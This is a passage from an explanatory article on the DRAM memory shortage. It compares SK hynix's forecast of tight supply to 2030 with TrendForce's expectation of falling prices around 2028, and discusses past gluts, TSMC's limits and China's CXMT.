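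Converting old lines to newer processes is the quickest alternative. SK hynix plans to rapidly raise the share of its newest process, 1c, according to 杨 (2026), *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*. But Patel and colleagues point out that a conversion can reduce output at first, because makers must replace machines and yields on a new process start low. Makers have also taken capacity from other products. Samsung said in November 2025 that it would move some flash production to DRAM, even though flash was scarce too.

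### Past gluts

Earlier booms give makers good reason to be careful. After Windows PCs caused a shortage in 1993 and 1994, companies announced plans for about 50 new fabs in 1995 and 1996. Yields improved quickly at the same time, and the shortage turned into a glut, according to Patel and colleagues. In 2010, a boom driven by smartphones and cloud computing ended within the year, when one common contract price fell 46% between the first half and November.

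Gluts are deep because makers have already paid for their fabs, so running wafers is worthwhile as long as the chips sell for more than the cash cost of making them. Output therefore stays high while prices fall, and continuing process upgrades add still more memory. In the worst slumps, makers have ended up using as little as half their capacity, compared with about 95% in a boom.

The worked example also shows why makers should fear a small surplus, which lowers the price as steeply as a shortage of a few percent raises it. If makers expand from 104 to 125 units to meet the extra demand, the price returns to $1 and their revenue falls from $348 to $125.

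### Logic fabs and TSMC

TSMC could not make up the DRAM shortfall by running DRAM on its logic lines. Making DRAM requires machines that can etch its deep, narrow capacitors, while much of a logic fab's equipment is for making wiring. TSMC would have to replace a large part of the equipment, develop a memory process, design the chips and persuade server makers to approve them. That would take years, as building a new fab does. It would also take wafers away from customers such as Nvidia and Apple, when TSMC already has more orders for N2 than it can easily meet.

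The Information reported that TSMC had begun planning 3D DRAM, which stacks memory cells in layers within a die, at Nvidia's request. In Tom's Hardware's *TSMC denies exploring 3D DRAM at Nvidia's request*, published on 7 November, a TSMC spokesperson said that the company always focuses on its core foundry business and that its mission is to serve the logic industry. Tom's Hardware reasonably takes this as a denial, although the statement does not directly rule out research on memory. 3D DRAM is still years from the market, so it could not relieve the present shortage even if the report were right.

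### CXMT

China's CXMT is the main challenger to the three large makers. Its share of global DRAM revenue has reached 10%, up from 4% a year earlier, according to Counterpoint figures quoted by Burke and colleagues. Because the market more than quadrupled over that year, this implies that CXMT's revenue rose roughly tenfold. Higher prices account for much of the increase, but CXMT has also expanded quickly.

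CXMT has a strong incentive to continue. At the September contract price of $3.00 per gigabit, even DRAM with the density of 1y, the oldest process in Kurnal's chart, is worth $0.66 per square millimetre, as much as the chart's figure for 1b. CXMT may sell for less than the contract price, but it can clearly make money on processes that its larger rivals have left behind.

Older processes also limit how much CXMT can ease the shortage. A 1y wafer holds half as much memory as a 1b wafer, and a 1z wafer holds 63% as much, based on Kurnal's density figures. Equipment is another obstacle. Samsung and other large makers used to sell their old machines to budget manufacturers when they upgraded. Burch reports that Korean companies have been storing working machines instead, because they fear American retaliation if they sell to firms with links to China.

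CXMT hopes to catch up with a smaller memory cell. A 4F² cell would take up a third less area than the usual 6F² cell, so 50% more cells would fit in the same space. According to headlines collected by 第一财经, CXMT is close to introducing the design, but Micron's president says Micron studied it for 20 years and found no workable way to keep shrinking it. SK hynix is developing both 4F² cells and 3D DRAM, so the established makers disagree about the design. It is far from certain that the design will work, but if it does, CXMT could add a lot of memory without the most advanced lithography.

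### Shortage to 2030, or falling prices in 2028?

SK hynix has become more pessimistic about supply during 2026. In February, Burch reported that the company expected the shortage to last until 2028. By July its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, expected the shortage to peak in 2027 and continue through 2030, according to TechSpot's *SK Hynix predicts memory crunch will peak in 2027* (2026). The company repeated the 2030 date in October, saying supply would lag because new processes are difficult and construction takes a long time.

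SK hynix argues that AI raises its users' productivity and revenue, so they use more AI, which pays for more data centres. It expects spending to spread from a few large companies to ordinary businesses and governments, and later to self-driving cars and robots. According to 董, the company forecasts that the market for AI data-centre infrastructure will grow 40% a year until 2030. 钛媒体's *SK海力士CEO：内存芯片短缺将持续至2030年* reports that Kwak said in August that the risk of oversupply was low because memory is no longer a simple standard commodity. Kwak thought any downturn would be gentle.

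TrendForce expects prices to start falling much sooner. On 18 November it forecast that DRAM prices would rise 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second and at most 5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes. IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026) reports that a week later TrendForce cut its 2027 DRAM revenue forecast to $1.153 trillion. It still described supply as tight, with prices possibly flat in the second half of the year. On 27 November it said prices would start to fall in the first quarter of 2028, or in the last quarter of 2027 if server companies cut back more sharply and buyers used up their stocks.

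Even the reduced revenue forecast is 69% above 2026 revenue. If shipments grow by 25%, the average price would be 35% higher than in 2026. Most of that increase had already happened by November, because much lower prices early in the year brought down the 2026 average.

TrendForce's main reasons concern demand. Changes in American policy may slow data-centre construction. Nvidia may finance "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI processors, less generously. International tensions may also affect where advanced chips can go. 第一财经 reports that companies have therefore begun to review their plans for 2027 and 2028. The shortage will ease if server shipments grow more slowly while memory output keeps rising, according to すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026).

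The two forecasts hardly conflict for 2027, since memory can be in short supply while prices level off. They are hard to reconcile from 2028, because prices would not fall for long across all kinds of DRAM if buyers still wanted much more than makers could supply.

SK hynix knows its own orders and fabs better than any outsider, but it also has a larger stake than TrendForce in how long people expect the shortage to last. Customers who expect it to last until 2030 are more likely to sign five-year agreements and accept high prices, and investors are more likely to hold the company's shares. SK hynix plans to install machines only as demand requires, which suggests it is less certain than its public statements imply. TrendForce does not sell memory, and its reputation depends on being roughly right, but it relies for information on the same companies across the industry that buy its research.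 It has also misjudged this boom before, when it had to raise its forecast for the first quarter of 2026 sharply after the quarter had begun.

Most other forecasters expect the market to ease before 2030. Counterpoint sees prices stabilising around the middle of 2027. Chiang (2026) reports in *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall* that the Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027, with a possible pullback in 2029. Goldman Sachs thinks 2027 could be the tightest year for DRAM supply in 15 years, but it is cautious about 2028 and has cut its price targets for Samsung and SK hynix shares. Investors had similar doubts in late October, when SK hynix shares were still down about half from their mid-year peak despite the company reporting record profits.

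Memory prices in 2028 will probably depend mainly on AI spending, because most of the fabs that could produce memory by then are already under construction. TrendForce's caution about that spending seems better founded than a forecast of uninterrupted growth to 2030, although demand that far ahead is hard to predict.

TrendForce's forecast would still leave DRAM well ahead of logic in value per square millimetre at the end of 2027. If a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip averages $51 in the fourth quarter of 2026, the forecast increases for the first half of 2027 would raise its price to between $55 and $61. If the price then stayed flat, 1b silicon would be worth about 2.5 to 2.7 times as much per square millimetre as N2 silicon, even with an N2 wafer at $42,800, the upper limit for 2027. The chip's price would have to fall 60–63% to eliminate that lead. DRAM prices fell by about that much after the booms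 of the 1990s and 2018, so an ordinary memory slump could be enough, but the gentle downturn that Kwak expects would not.
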